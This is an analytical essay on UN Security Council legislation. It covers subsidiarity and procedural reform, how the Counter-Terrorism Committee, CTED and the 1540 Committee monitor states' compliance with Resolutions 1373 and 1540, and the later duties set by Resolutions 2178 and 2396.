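*Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter*, an article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, argues that law cannot stop the UN's powers from growing at its members' expense, because there are no enforceable criteria for the limits of those powers and no court that states must use. It proposes relying instead on subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should leave a task to a lower one unless the higher can do it better. The principle has roots in Catholic social teaching. Pope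 John XXIII applied it to relations between a world authority and individual states in 1963, and the European Union later put it in its treaties. The article finds the same principle in Article 2(7) of the Charter, on domestic jurisdiction, and uses it as a test of who is best placed to make a rule and how they should make it, so that the UN secures peace without needless interference.

The principle gives the Council a fairly good case on export controls, because goods that many governments block can still get out through one lax port. India objected that the Council should not prescribe norms on export controls at all, because governments had often used them to deny technology to responsible countries with legitimate needs. That is a reason to worry about what the rules contain, but it doesn't show that each state could solve the problem alone.

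Resolution 1373 is harder to defend in one respect, because it makes no exception for purely domestic cases. If someone raises money in one town to attack another in the same country, it is hard to see what regulation by the Council adds.

For some tasks, regional arrangements may work better than national or global ones. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear materials through a joint agency, and Argentina suggested in the debate that other regions could copy it. A resolution that sets a goal and accepts such arrangements as a way of reaching it would interfere less than one that gives every state the same list of requirements.

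Subsidiarity has two weaknesses as an answer to the critics. First, the Council would decide whether a problem needs a world rule, and it is unlikely to decide against a draft that its members want to pass. Second, the principle only helps choose between higher and lower levels, so it gives no reason to prefer the Council to a treaty conference open to all states, since both are at the global level. Nepal and the Non-Aligned Movement objected to fifteen states writing rules for all the others, and showing that the world needs a common rule doesn't answer that objection.

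### What better procedure could change

Thomas Franck, one of the speakers on the 2004 panel, proposed that the Council amend its rules of procedure to require consultation before it adopts general duties. To save time, regional groups and groups with special interests could speak for their members. Chesterman called this a modest way forward. The amendment would make the practice of 2004 mandatory, so sponsors could not easily repeat the five-minute meeting of 2001. The Council could probably still waive its rules in a crisis, which is when it is most tempted to legislate, but it would have to do so openly.

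Nigeria went further and said in the open debate that a resolution with such grave implications should be temporary, "for greater legitimacy and accountability", and should give way to a negotiated treaty. Chesterman wrote that if the world has to accept legislation by the few, it should do so only with "the ongoing consent of the many". A single consultation before the vote can't provide ongoing consent. An expiry date would force the sponsors to persuade governments again, including any that had changed their minds. States outside the Council would still have no vote, but they could make renewal embarrassing.

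Enlarging the Council could make it more representative, and a UN panel on security threats had proposed two ways of expanding it to 24 members. Chesterman thought neither would solve the legitimacy problem, and he left open whether a larger Council would work better or worse. In 2004, a Council of 24 would still have bound 167 other states, and the five permanent members would still have had their vetoes.

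Making the Council slower could also damage its legitimacy. Binder and Heupel (2015) examined what governments said about the Council in General Assembly debates between 1991 and 2009, and concluded that it suffered from a legitimacy deficit. Johnstone (2024), in *Restoring the Legitimacy of the Security Council*, blames its present crisis mainly on its failure to respond to many threats. A few months of consultation on a permanent rule would do little harm by comparison, since the sponsors of Resolution 1540 spent longer than that discussing it among themselves. The veto is a much greater obstacle to action, and it also protects the five permanent members from the rules they make for others. Consultation and expiry dates would not change the veto, and the Charter lets each of the five block any amendment that would remove it.

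## How the Counter-Terrorism Committee monitored Resolution 1373

Resolution 1373 ordered every state to change its laws on terrorism and gave the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) the job of checking whether they did. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee.

The Counter-Terrorism Committee can't punish a government that ignores the resolution. Only the Council could do that, by a new decision that any permanent member could veto. The committee also doesn't keep a list of terrorists whose money states must freeze. A separate committee, set up under Resolution 1267, kept the list of al-Qaeda and Taliban names. The Counter-Terrorism Committee can check whether a country has made terrorist financing a crime. But Resolution 1373 doesn't define terrorism, so the committee has no agreed definition to cite if that country's law covers peaceful strikers or leaves out an armed group the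 government favors.

The committee can ask questions, and in its first years it did so almost entirely by letter.

### Three rounds of reports

By April 2002, more than three months after the deadline, 50 states had not sent a first report, according to the meeting record of the UN Security Council (2002). Roughly three-quarters had therefore reported, and every UN member eventually did.

The committee's experts read each report and drafted questions, which the state answered in its next report, by a date the committee set. A government that answered therefore received more questions, and many governments fell behind. *Letter dated 31 October 2003 from the Chairman* (Arias, 2003) lists 58 states with overdue reports. Of these, 27 owed their second report and 31 their third.

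A missing report was poor evidence that a government opposed the rules. CBS News' *58 Nations Miss Terror Deadline* noted that almost all of the 58 were developing countries in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. They included Kiribati, Palau and Nauru, and a very small civil service would understandably put off a long questionnaire about banking law. Sweden, Slovenia and Latvia were also late. Botswana had been among the first to ratify the terrorist financing convention, yet its second report was sixteen months overdue.

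A year later the problem had grown, and the Council called on 78 of the UN's 191 members to send their overdue reports urgently, according to OODA Loop (2004), a security news site. Outsiders cannot easily update that count because the committee decided not to publish the national reports it received after 2006.

### An expert staff

The Council had already concluded that the committee needed more help, and on 26 March 2004 it adopted Resolution 1535, which created the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED). CTED is an office of specialists in New York whose mandate the Council must renew every few years. By 2012 it had about forty experts in subjects such as legislative drafting, terrorist financing and border control, and cost about $8 million a year, according to the International Peace Institute (2012). That is around $41,000 for each UN member, too little for CTED to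 inspect countries closely on its own.

The Counter-Terrorism Committee could also visit states to see how they were implementing the resolution. The Committee's *Assessments* records 205 visits to 119 member states by September 2024, or about ten a year, including some held partly online during the pandemic. The other 74 member states had never had a visit. According to the United Nations press service, the director of the Committee's Executive Directorate (CTED) told the Council in February 2026 that the countries visited in 2025 included Austria and Cameroon.

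CTED also made the questions more uniform. According to a briefing by the chair of the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee (2013), the committee had replaced its earlier assessment form with a detailed survey of each state and a shorter overview. CTED also compiled a technical guide in 2009 to help officials work out what Resolution 1373 requires, and revised it in 2017. More recent guidance covers new technology. Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), a forecast of the Council's work for December, lists non-binding principles on drones from 2023 and on financial technology from January 2025. The committee had also promised principles on information and communication technologies, but had not started work on them by the end of November 2025.

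The monitoring work has kept growing because the Council has adopted more than forty further counter-terrorism resolutions since 2001, on subjects from aviation security to foreign fighters. CTED has to ask states about those as well.

### One monitoring cycle

Under CTED's *Revised procedures for the Counter-Terrorism Committee's stocktaking* (2021), work on a country that has agreed to a visit begins in New York. A CTED officer fills in the survey using the country's past reports, government websites and material from other international bodies. In 2001 the state wrote the first document itself, so this at least spares a small ministry from writing a report from scratch. According to the committee's guide, *The electronic Detailed Implementation Survey (eDIS) and the Overview of Implementation Assessment*, the survey has 77 questions, most of them with subquestions, and 24 more for countries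 that have already had a visit.

The officer then writes the overview, which summarizes how far the country has carried out the Council's resolutions, what it should do next and what help it needs. It goes first to a subcommittee of diplomats and then to the full committee. Each has five days to object, and silence counts as approval. A single government can delay the text by objecting, and any substantive change requires a meeting. The diplomats receive the survey for information only, so they negotiate over the overview and leave the detailed answers to CTED.

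The chair sends both documents to the country, which normally has twelve months to correct them and reply. If it doesn't, the subcommittee can invite its ambassador to a meeting, send a reminder or postpone the deadline. These steps are even milder than the committee's response in 2003, when the chairman published the names of late states. CTED now keeps the list of late states internal, although the procedures also require the committee to post the dates of its letters and of the replies on its website.

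For the visit itself, the CTC chooses countries once a year, and CTED then asks each government for permission. Experts from bodies such as Interpol and the World Customs Organization often join the team, which meets ministers and officials and inspects places such as border posts. At the end, it tells the government its main findings. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's outline of the cycle sets these deadlines for what follows:

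- Within two weeks, the team sends preliminary findings to the committee, which discusses them with the country present.
- Within 45 days of the visit, the country gets a full draft report. It has 30 days to comment, and CTED has another 15 to consider the comments.
- Committee members may amend the draft before they adopt it. The country then has 30 days to say which parts should stay confidential.
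- Within nine months of receiving the final report, the country describes what it has done about the recommendations. The committee may also ask for an oral briefing, to take place within 15 months.

If every deadline is met, the draft report reaches the committee three months after the visit. *CTED's Mandate Renewal*, which former CTED staff member Naureen Chowdhury Fink wrote for The Global Observatory in November 2025, says some reports are finished much later, if ever.

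The last stage is assistance, which the committee does not provide itself, as the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *What We Do* explains. Instead, CTED puts countries in touch with donors. If a visit showed that border guards could not check passports against a database of stolen ones, CTED could pass that need on to other UN agencies, unless the government asked to keep it private. In 2003, Arias encouraged states with late reports by telling them that reporting promptly was the best way to find assistance.

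CTED first visited Kyrgyzstan in April 2012 and returned for three days in February 2016. The government then described its progress, including important amendments to its laws, according to the Eurasian Group's *CTED undertakes follow-up assessment visit to Kyrgyzstan* (2016). This is how the system should work, though the follow-up came almost four years after the first visit.

Throughout this cycle, the committee treats each government as willing to comply but lacking the means. This is sensible for a country short of trained customs officers. But an unwilling government can refuse a visit or ignore the recommendations, and the committee can only send another letter.

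### Laws passed and attacks prevented

The clearest change since 2001 is in the law. Nearly every state has now joined the terrorist financing convention, which requires its parties to make the financing of terrorism a crime. The CTC kept asking states about joining. Switzerland, Greece, the Philippines, South Africa, Qatar and the Maldives have voluntarily reported what they did after their assessments. Fink finds CTED's influence easier to identify in these cases, but she notes that a state can choose which recommendations to mention.

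It is hard to say how much of the change the CTC caused, because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, was pressing for similar changes. In October 2001, a month after Resolution 1373, FATF added recommendations on terrorist financing that included many of the same measures. Unlike the CTC, FATF publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. Foreign banks may then become reluctant to deal with those countries, so a finance minister who ignores the CTC's letters may well take the threat of being listed seriously.

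The CTC also relies on the FATF's work. CTED's procedures list the FATF and its regional partners among the sources that officers should use to fill in the survey. This makes sense because the FATF's standards specify what an adequate financing law contains, and Resolution 1373 does not. But a good result in the financing part of the survey may therefore be due to the FATF, with the CTC only recording it.

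A state may also pass a law that its prosecutors can't use. In the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Global implementation survey*, CTED found that many states still struggled to get intelligence agencies and the criminal justice system to work together in ways that respected human rights. Much of the information about terrorist plots comes from intelligence agencies, so where the two don't work together, a prosecutor may have a modern statute but no evidence to bring to court.

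There is no good estimate of whether the laws prevented attacks. In September 2026 the Council expressed concern about rising deaths from terrorism and its spread to new areas, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026). Defenders of Resolution 1373 therefore can't cite a fall in terrorism as evidence that it worked, but the rise doesn't prove that it failed, because there might have been more attacks without it. Wars and weak governments also affect the number of attacks, and every country came under the resolution on the same day, so there is no group of exempt countries to compare with the rest.

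The effect on terrorist financing is slightly easier to guess at. CTED's director, Natalia Gherman, told the Council in September 2026 that this financing was becoming more decentralised and harder to detect. Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026) reports that she mentioned cash couriers, informal transfer networks, crowdfunding and virtual assets. Tighter banking rules may have pushed some money into these channels. If so, the rules had some benefit because they made fundraising less convenient, but it's impossible to tell how many attacks that stopped. The Council had also conceded in a January 2025 statement that military, police and intelligence measures alone would not defeat terrorism (United Nations, 2025).

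Better evidence may exist inside the UN. In Resolution 2617 (2021), the Council asked CTED to review the effectiveness and impact of its visits and recommendations. Four years later, Fink wrote in The Global Observatory that this review was still unavailable to the public or the wider UN membership, and that it remained unclear how far states acted on the reports. Finland has published its own assessment, but few other states have. CTED also produced global surveys comparing countries' progress until the Council ended them in 2021. The committee has what it calls the largest known database on counter-terrorism, but outsiders can't use it to check whether the monitoring works.

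### Human rights came late

The first chair of the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC), the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, told the Security Council in January 2002 that monitoring compliance with human rights law was outside the committee's mandate. In August 2005 another UN body, the Commission on Human Rights, appointed Martin Scheinin as the first special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. Scheinin, an unpaid independent expert, described his approach to governments as "not primarily confrontational" in UN News' *More than 100 reports due to UN anti-terror panels not yet submitted*. In May 2006 the CTC adopted guidance in which it told its Executive Directorate (CTED) to advise it on human rights law.

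By then most states had sent at least two reports, and many had already rewritten their criminal codes. A government that passed a very broad terrorism law in 2002 could report it as compliance, and the committee, which had put human rights outside its mandate, had little reason to object. The timing mattered because it is easier to influence a bill than to persuade a government to give up a power it already uses.

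The Madrid Guiding Principles of 2015 and their 2018 addendum improved on this by encouraging states to consider human rights and consult civil society. In October 2025, twenty-four years after the Council ordered states to punish terrorist acts, CTED held a meeting with the UN human rights office and the special rapporteur on how to define such acts consistently with human rights law. But the Council's members still disagree about how far CTED should go on human rights. When they renewed its mandate in 2021, Ireland proposed that CTED report on the practical steps it had taken to bring human rights and gender into its work, but the resolution did not include this requirement.

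*Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad account of the damage. Written for the Global Center on Cooperative Security, a research organisation, it draws on consultations with more than 100 representatives of civil society, governments and the UN. The paper concludes that governments have routinely used terrorism laws against political opponents, journalists, human rights defenders, minorities and civil society groups, and that the lack of a definition of terrorism helped them do it. It reports that UN human rights experts have documented thousands of violations affecting millions of people. It also argues that in many places, state measures such as mass surveillance and arbitrary detention do more harm than the terrorism they are meant to stop.

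This is strong evidence that the abuse is widespread, but weaker evidence of how much Resolution 1373 added to it. A government that wants to jail a journalist can usually find a law on sedition or public order, and many used such laws before 2001. The resolution gave these governments a better excuse. The Council could have reduced this risk by copying the financing convention's guarantee of fair treatment into the resolution.

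The assistance that follows a visit could also help security forces that commit grave violations. Much of it comes from the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, a separate body created in 2017, which has received more than $400 million in contributions since then. A UN policy of 2011 bars support to foreign security forces where there is a real risk of grave violations and the authorities take no steps to prevent them. But Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues point out that the policy sets no clear threshold for stopping support, and they found little evidence that the office suspends its work when it can't reduce the risk.

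They cite the Arab Interior Ministers Council, which the office helped with a regional counter-terrorism strategy. UN human rights experts and civil society groups have criticised the council for misusing international legal measures and Interpol notices to pursue people across borders. Training is unlikely to help in a case like this, because the abuse doesn't come from a lack of skill.

The General Assembly has not fixed the problem either. In 2006 it adopted a Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, which has respect for human rights as one of its four parts. It always updated the strategy by consensus until 1 July 2026, when the latest update went to a vote. Ben Saul, who became special rapporteur in 2023, describes the result in *A House Divided* (2026), published by ICCT, a research centre in The Hague. Only three states voted against the update, which he takes as a sign that most governments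 remain committed to human rights, at least in words. But the Assembly carried over its 2023 text without strengthening the protections.

### Renewed until 2029

CTED's mandate was due to expire at the end of 2025. On 29 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2810, which extends the mandate to 5 January 2029 without changing CTED's tasks. Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), a note on the negotiations, says the length of the extension was the only contentious point. The United States, which drafted the text, wanted the mandate to end in March 2028. The other fourteen members preferred the usual four years, and thirteen of them formally objected before the two sides settled on a date in between.

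Fink had hoped that the members would use the renewal to decide what CTED does best and give it the resources for that. They avoided the question, perhaps because reopening the text would also have reopened the argument about human rights. At least one permanent member had seemed likely to propose changes to the human rights language, so keeping the old text protected that language but also left the gaps in place.

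The Council held a meeting on terrorism to mark 11 September 2026, the twenty-fifth anniversary of the 2001 attacks. Its members had argued over whether to name particular groups and what to say about new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). In the statement they agreed on, they expressed concern about terrorists' use of drones and the internet. Gherman warned that artificial intelligence was making recruitment faster and more precise, especially among young people.

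These give CTED more subjects to examine, and it may have less money for the work. In October, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a UN budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, $40.8 million below the 2026 level, which would abolish or downgrade more posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). He added that savings alone wouldn't solve the UN's shortage of cash, because members also had to pay their dues on time. CTED's funding comes from the regular budget. If it has to cut spending, it can still fill in surveys from New York, but it will probably make fewer visits, which are its main chance to compare what a government has written with what its border guards and prosecutors do.

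## How the 1540 Committee monitored weapons controls

Like the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC), the 1540 Committee can't punish a state that ignores the rules, and it has always had a smaller staff than the CTC's executive directorate, CTED. The Council extended the 1540 Committee's original two-year term by two years in 2006, three in 2008 and ten in 2011. Over that time the committee built a system of reports, tables, visits and requests for help, and almost every step depends on the cooperation of the state concerned.

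### From a national report to the matrix

A state first sends the committee a report on its laws and controls. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent one by March 2026. The other eight were more than 21 years past the deadline.

Many of the reports that states have sent to the 1540 Committee are old. The committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) counted 430 by April 2016, of which 331 had arrived by the end of 2008, and 63 states had reported only once. The committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) put the total at 539 on 6 August 2025, so states had added only 109 reports in a little over nine years. Liberia last reported in 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament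 Affairs.

The committee's experts enter this information into the matrix, a standard table they fill in for each state. Because so many reports are out of date, the experts increasingly rely on official documents that governments have published. They send the draft matrix to the state for comment. The committee then approves it and, if the state consents, posts it on the committee's website.

Each cell covers one element of the resolution, such as a law against possessing biological weapons or a penalty for exporting without a licence. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the experts can leave a cell blank or enter one of three marks:

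- "X" means that they found evidence of a measure relevant to that element.
- "?" means that the evidence may be incomplete or beside the point.
- "NA" means that the element doesn't apply, because the state has declared in a binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities.

A blank means only that the experts lacked the information to enter an X or a question mark, so the country may still have a law.

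In 2016 the committee called its matrices an important means of measuring progress and based most of its conclusions on them. So when it insists that the matrix is not a tool for measuring compliance, it is partly being diplomatic.

### Visits and action plans

The committee visits a state only when that state invites it. It made its first visit in 2011 and had made 21 by April 2016. The Stimson Center points out that the 1540 experts, unlike those who serve other Council committees, have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted. The committee itself can do slightly more to seek invitations. In 2016 it recommended that it should propose visits to states, and in 2024 it wrote to every UN member asking about any plans to invite the committee.

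During a visit, the committee's experts usually go through the resolution with officials who rarely meet one another, such as customs officers, health officials and diplomats. Visits often lead to a voluntary national action plan, in which the government sets out what it intends to do and in what order. By August 2025, 39 states had sent the committee 48 plans, including updates.

The work can be slow even when a government wants a plan and has outside money to write one, as in Costa Rica. The Organization of American States ran a first workshop there in August 2025. At a second, in April 2026, more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked on turning the government's priorities into specific measures. Germany paid for the second workshop, where the delivery company DHL explained how it screens shipments and customers. The government still has to carry out the plan.

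States can also review each other. In 2013 Polish officials examined Croatia's controls in Zagreb, and a few months later Croatian officials examined Poland's in Warsaw. Few other states have done this, although a reviewer who runs a licensing office at home probably notices things that a diplomat would miss.

Between visits, the committee deals with an official whom the government names as its point of contact. The number of states with one rose from 94 in 2016 to 157 in March 2026. But the Stimson Center reports that when researchers surveyed these officials in 2020, only 34 of the 105 they reached replied, and many were unsure of their role. The committee has since resumed training courses for them.

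### Matching requests with donors

A government that can't afford radiation detectors for its port, or has nobody to draft an export law, can ask the committee for help. The committee has no budget for detectors, so its experts look for a donor. They keep a list of requests and post summaries online if the requesting state agrees. In November 2025, 46 states and 20 international organisations were offering assistance, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025).

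Donors have mostly ignored the requests. Of the 47 states registered as donors in 2016, only eight had ever answered a request from another state. Most of the replies didn't address what the government had asked for, and a third either pointed to projects already under way or depended on funding from someone else. States and other donors had put $7.6 million into a UN trust fund for this work, but the UN spent most of it on workshops and similar outreach.

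Donors, for their part, complained that many requests were too vague to act on. The committee had published a form in 2007 to help governments be specific, but few used it.

Requests for help then became rare, and the committee suspected that states had stopped asking because so little arrived. The 1540 Committee reported receiving four requests for matchmaking with providers of help in 2021, none in 2022 and four in 2024. In November 2024 it revised its procedures to speed up replies.

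This record probably understates how much help countries got. The experts knew of several assistance programmes that nobody had officially reported to the committee, including some in states that had asked it for help. Donors seem to prefer dealing directly with governments, so the committee can't tell which countries have been helped or overlooked. The programmes it did know about were concentrated in a few countries.

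### The experts and the need for consensus

The Group of Experts carries out most of the work described so far. The Council authorised eight posts in 2011 and nine from 2012, but because of slow recruitment and sudden departures, an average of only about six experts were on duty between 2011 and 2016. In March 2026, six of the nine posts were filled, and the committee was considering the three vacancies.

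The committee decides by consensus, and a circulated proposal passes if no member objects. This gives each of the ten elected members an effective veto, which they lack in the Council itself. One government can delay the yearly programme of work, or keep an expert's post empty by objecting to the candidates.

In 2025 the committee's members considered six versions of its programme of work but didn't agree on any of them. The committee also had no chair until 29 May, because the Council was late in assigning the chairs of its committees. Until then, the country holding the Council's presidency, which changes every month, ran the meetings.

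The disagreement is partly about how much freedom the experts should have. The committee must approve their proposals, again with no objections. According to Security Council Report, the United States wants less oversight, while Russia wants the experts to work under strict direction and accuses others of trying to expand the experts' role. In November 2025 the United States complained that the experts could not attend regional meetings because one Council member, which Security Council Report doesn't name, opposed their attendance.

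The members agreed much more easily in 2026. Britain, the committee's vice-chair since 2011, wrote a single draft of the programme, and the members adopted it with minor changes. Laura Navalta, the British mission's disarmament expert, told UNODA that the draft deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. This gave the committee a programme on time, but it also gives the member most likely to object a large say in what the committee attempts.

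Despite the deadlock of 2025, the committee approved a guide to export controls that year and took part in 26 outreach events, down from 88 in 2013.

### The arithmetic of the 2016 review

For the 2016 review, the experts updated the matrices of all 193 states. They counted 332 fields for each state, or 64,076 in total. They had recorded a measure in 30,632 of these fields (48 per cent), an average of 159 per state.

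Dividing the committee's totals by 193 also shows how the 332 fields are spread across the resolution's duties:

| Duty | Fields per state | Recorded, all weapons | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Rise since 2011, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions on non-state actors (paragraph 2) | 78 | 66% | 61% | 74% | 62% | 15 |
| Accounting, security and physical protection (paragraph 3a and b) | 98 | 42% | 53% | 40% | 27% | 5 |
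| Border and export controls (paragraph 3c and d) | 156 | 43% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 5 |
| All fields | 332 | 48% | 51% | 50% | 42% | 7 |

States had made the most progress on prohibitions, which a parliament can pass in a single law. They had made less progress on tasks that need inspectors, guards and trained customs officers, and the least on tracking dangerous biological materials. Only 52 states had a recorded law on accounting for the production of these materials, compared with 179 for nuclear materials.

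The 2016 report uses the 2011 matrices as its baseline, although the committee's previous comprehensive review was in 2009. The closest figures to that review are from 2008, when the average state had 93 measures recorded, or roughly 28 per cent of the fields. This rose to 134 measures, or roughly 41 per cent, in 2011 and to roughly 48 per cent in 2016. The average state therefore gained about fourteen measures a year up to 2011 and only about five a year afterwards. Some slowing was to be expected, since most states sent their reports in the early years and had passed the easier laws first.

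The figures also varied widely around the average. Western states had 85 per cent of the possible measures, while African states had 28 per cent. The gap was wider for border and export controls, where Western states had 90 per cent and African states had 18 per cent. Africa's overall share had risen by ten points since 2011, which the committee linked to its closer work with the African Union.

It also found that states that attended more events on the resolution had more measures in place, but acknowledged that these governments may have been keener to begin with. States with few measures in 2011 also had more cells left to fill. The committee's own work probably contributed to the rise, though the figures can't show how much.

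### What an X leaves out

An X records that a measure exists, but the committee warns that it doesn't show the state has fully met the obligation. Suppose a country has a regulation requiring veterinary laboratories to lock up dangerous microbes. The experts can cite the regulation and enter an X for secure storage, whether inspectors visit every laboratory each year or have never visited one.

The matrix has separate cells for enforcement, but the committee uses "enforcement measures" and "penalties" almost interchangeably. A filled enforcement cell therefore usually means that the law sets a punishment, whether or not anyone has been investigated or fined.

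Even by this undemanding test, fewer states had enforcement measures than had laws. In 2016, 146 states had a law against private manufacture of nuclear weapons, but only 117 had a measure to enforce it. For accounting of nuclear material in production, the figures were 179 and 108. Most of those 179 states were counted because of their agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which they might well have signed without Resolution 1540.

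Laws on missiles and other means of delivering nuclear weapons are more revealing, because neither the nuclear treaties nor the terrorism conventions cover them. A state that outlaws these means of delivery for private groups is probably doing so because of the resolution. Forty states had such a law in 2011, and only 41 did in 2016. This suggests that many governments pass the laws their treaties require and then report them under Resolution 1540, without checking whether the resolution requires more. The committee similarly concluded that in many instances treaty-based laws did not cover all the resolution's obligations.

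Some changes in the totals came from the experts revising their records, not from states changing their laws. Ten fewer states had a recorded law on accounting for biological materials in 2016 than in 2011, because the experts had reviewed existing laws and decided they covered less than previously thought. In other cases the experts added laws from before 2010 that they had missed. The seven-point rise therefore reflects both new laws and these corrections.

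A single percentage also gives every field equal weight. A country with no nuclear material counts for the same 332 fields as a country with reactors, although one UN regional group has about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another has four. The committee acknowledged that the matrix does not account for a state's industry or its place in world trade. The 48 per cent is a fair measure of how much law the experts found, but it does not mean that the world is half protected, because a missing law in a major port could matter more than a hundred blank fields elsewhere.

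A government cannot enforce its laws where it has lost control. In a background paper for the review, the 1540 Committee (2016) noted that improvised chemical weapons had been used in the Middle East and that the armed group ISIL held large areas of territory. A better export law would have had no effect in those areas.

### Resolution 2663 and the next review

According to the United Nations, the Council endorsed the 2016 findings in Resolution 2325 and called for more help for states that lacked the means to comply. It unanimously adopted Resolution 2663 on 30 November 2022, after another comprehensive review that year. The resolution extends the committee's mandate to the end of November 2032. It also requires open briefings for states outside the Council and two more comprehensive reviews, one before December 2027 and one before the mandate next comes up for renewal.

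Resolution 2663 also encouraged the committee to write voluntary technical guides, the idea that had been stalled since 2011. In September 2025 the committee approved one on export controls, covering legislation, licensing and lists of controlled goods. It gives small governments more definite guidance than the phrase "appropriate effective".

The 1540 Committee agreed in December 2025 on how to conduct the 2027 review. It had already told states that the experts would begin updating the matrices in 2026 (1540 Committee, 2025). States had until the end of May to send new information. Navalta expects translation to take longer than before because of UN staff cuts and vacancies among the experts. Britain plans to revise its whole matrix, with several ministries taking part.

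The 2027 results will be difficult to compare with those of 2016 because in 2017 the committee approved a new template intended to reduce the number of fields. A higher percentage in 2027 could partly reflect a shorter table. The review would be more useful if the experts also recalculated the 2016 figures using only the fields that remain. Better still, they could ask states how many licences they had refused or laboratories they had inspected, although a government could decline to answer.

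### How it compares with the Counter-Terrorism Committee

The 1540 Committee had fourteen dedicated staff in 2016, counting all nine expert posts as filled, compared with CTED's roughly forty experts. It also shared three UN officials with other Council bodies. With six experts, the Committee can't study 193 countries in depth, and each expert has to cover nuclear, chemical and biological controls as well as customs law.

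The 1540 Committee also has less access to states than the CTC. The CTC made about ten visits a year up to 2024, while the 1540 Committee made 21 in its first five years of visiting and reported four in the year to November 2025. Both need the government's consent, but the CTC makes the first approach, so a government with weak laws has to refuse if it wants to avoid a visit. The 1540 Committee mostly waits for invitations, which governments with something to hide are unlikely to send. Its experts partly got round this by joining CTC visits to eight states between 2011 and 2016, including Myanmar, Uzbekistan and Italy.

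Both committees treat governments as partners who need help, but the 1540 Committee is gentler. The CTC sends recommendations after a visit, while the 1540 Committee helps a government write its own plan. This approach suits countries that lack lawyers or equipment, and it may be the most that states such as India and Pakistan would have tolerated, given what they said in 2004. But it gives the committee little to say to a government that is content to leave cells in its matrix blank.

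The 1540 Committee publishes its matrices, so anyone can read them and count the gaps, whereas CTED's survey answers stay inside the UN. But the CTC obtained a first report from every UN member, which the 1540 Committee has not done in more than two decades. The pressure on governments after September 2001 probably helped the CTC get those reports.

The 1540 Committee and the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) often asked states for the same laws, so it is hard to credit either committee alone with the laws that followed. In 2011 the 1540 experts found controls on financing the illicit trade in nuclear materials in only 33 states. By 2016 they had found them in 109, one of the largest increases in the matrix. Most of these controls were general laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, which the CTC and the Financial Action Task Force had been demanding for years.

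## What the Council did after 2004, and how its rules can be changed or ended

The Council did not impose another general duty on every state until September 2014, ten years after Resolution 1540. At the time, thousands of people were travelling to Syria and Iraq to join the Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front, a group linked to al-Qaeda. UN monitors put the number at more than 13,000, from over 80 countries.

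### Foreign fighters

US President Barack Obama chaired the Council's meeting on 24 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism* (2014). The fifteen members voted unanimously for Resolution 2178. The meeting lasted over four hours and included more than fifty speakers. The United Nations' *CTED Executive Director welcomes Security Council resolution on foreign terrorist fighters* (2014) reports that 104 states, more than half of the UN's members, co-sponsored the text.

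Three of its paragraphs contain new orders. Paragraph 5 requires states to prevent and suppress the recruiting, transporting and equipping of people who travel abroad for terrorist acts or training, and the financing of their trips. Under paragraph 6, states must make it a serious crime to travel or try to travel for these purposes, or to pay for or organise such travel. Under paragraph 8, a state with credible information that someone has such plans must keep that person out, though it need not turn away its own nationals or permanent residents.

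The war in Syria prompted Resolution 2178, but its duties apply to travel to any country for any terrorist cause, and they have no end date. It is therefore legislation in the same sense as Resolutions 1373 and 1540. It also relied less on existing law than Resolution 1373, which took much of its content from a convention. Musmeci (2023) argues in *Taking Stock* that no treaty or general rule of international law covered foreign terrorist fighters, so the Council created these obligations from nothing.

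The resolution also repeated the main fault of Resolution 1373 by not defining terrorist acts. Its preamble defines a foreign terrorist fighter only as someone who travels abroad for terrorist acts or training. The missing definition matters more for travel than for bombing, because a person at an airport has not yet hurt anyone. The case depends on what the traveller intended and whether that counts as terrorism under the country's law. Martin Scheinin, the former UN special rapporteur, called the resolution a "huge backlash".

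The Council paid more attention to rights than it had in 2001. States must carry out paragraph 5 consistently with human rights, refugee and humanitarian law, and the preamble states the same requirement for all counter-terrorism measures. But paragraph 6, which requires states to create the new crimes, has no such condition.

### Passenger data and biometrics

By December 2017 the Islamic State had lost nearly all its territory, and governments worried about fighters going home or moving to other countries. The Council responded with Resolution 2396, which it adopted by 15 votes to 0. The record of the UN Security Council's *8148th meeting* (2017) lists 66 sponsors. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2396 (2017)* (2017) requires every state to:

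- make airlines send its authorities advance passenger information, which is the identity data in a traveller's passport;
- develop the ability to collect and analyse passenger name records, the data that airlines hold about bookings;
- keep watch lists or databases of known and suspected terrorists;
- set up systems to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images.

Resolution 2178 "called upon" states to require advance passenger information. Three years later the Council ordered them to, using the verb "decides". Two months before that order, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, had made the same practice one of its standards, and many countries had not yet applied it. Under the aviation treaty, a state that can't meet an ICAO standard may notify the agency and depart from it, but the Council's order doesn't allow this.

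The Council ordered states to build systems for collecting passenger name records and at the same time urged ICAO to write a standard for using and protecting the data, so the duty to collect came before the common rules on privacy. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the special rapporteur, warned that governments could use such measures against people who disagreed with them.

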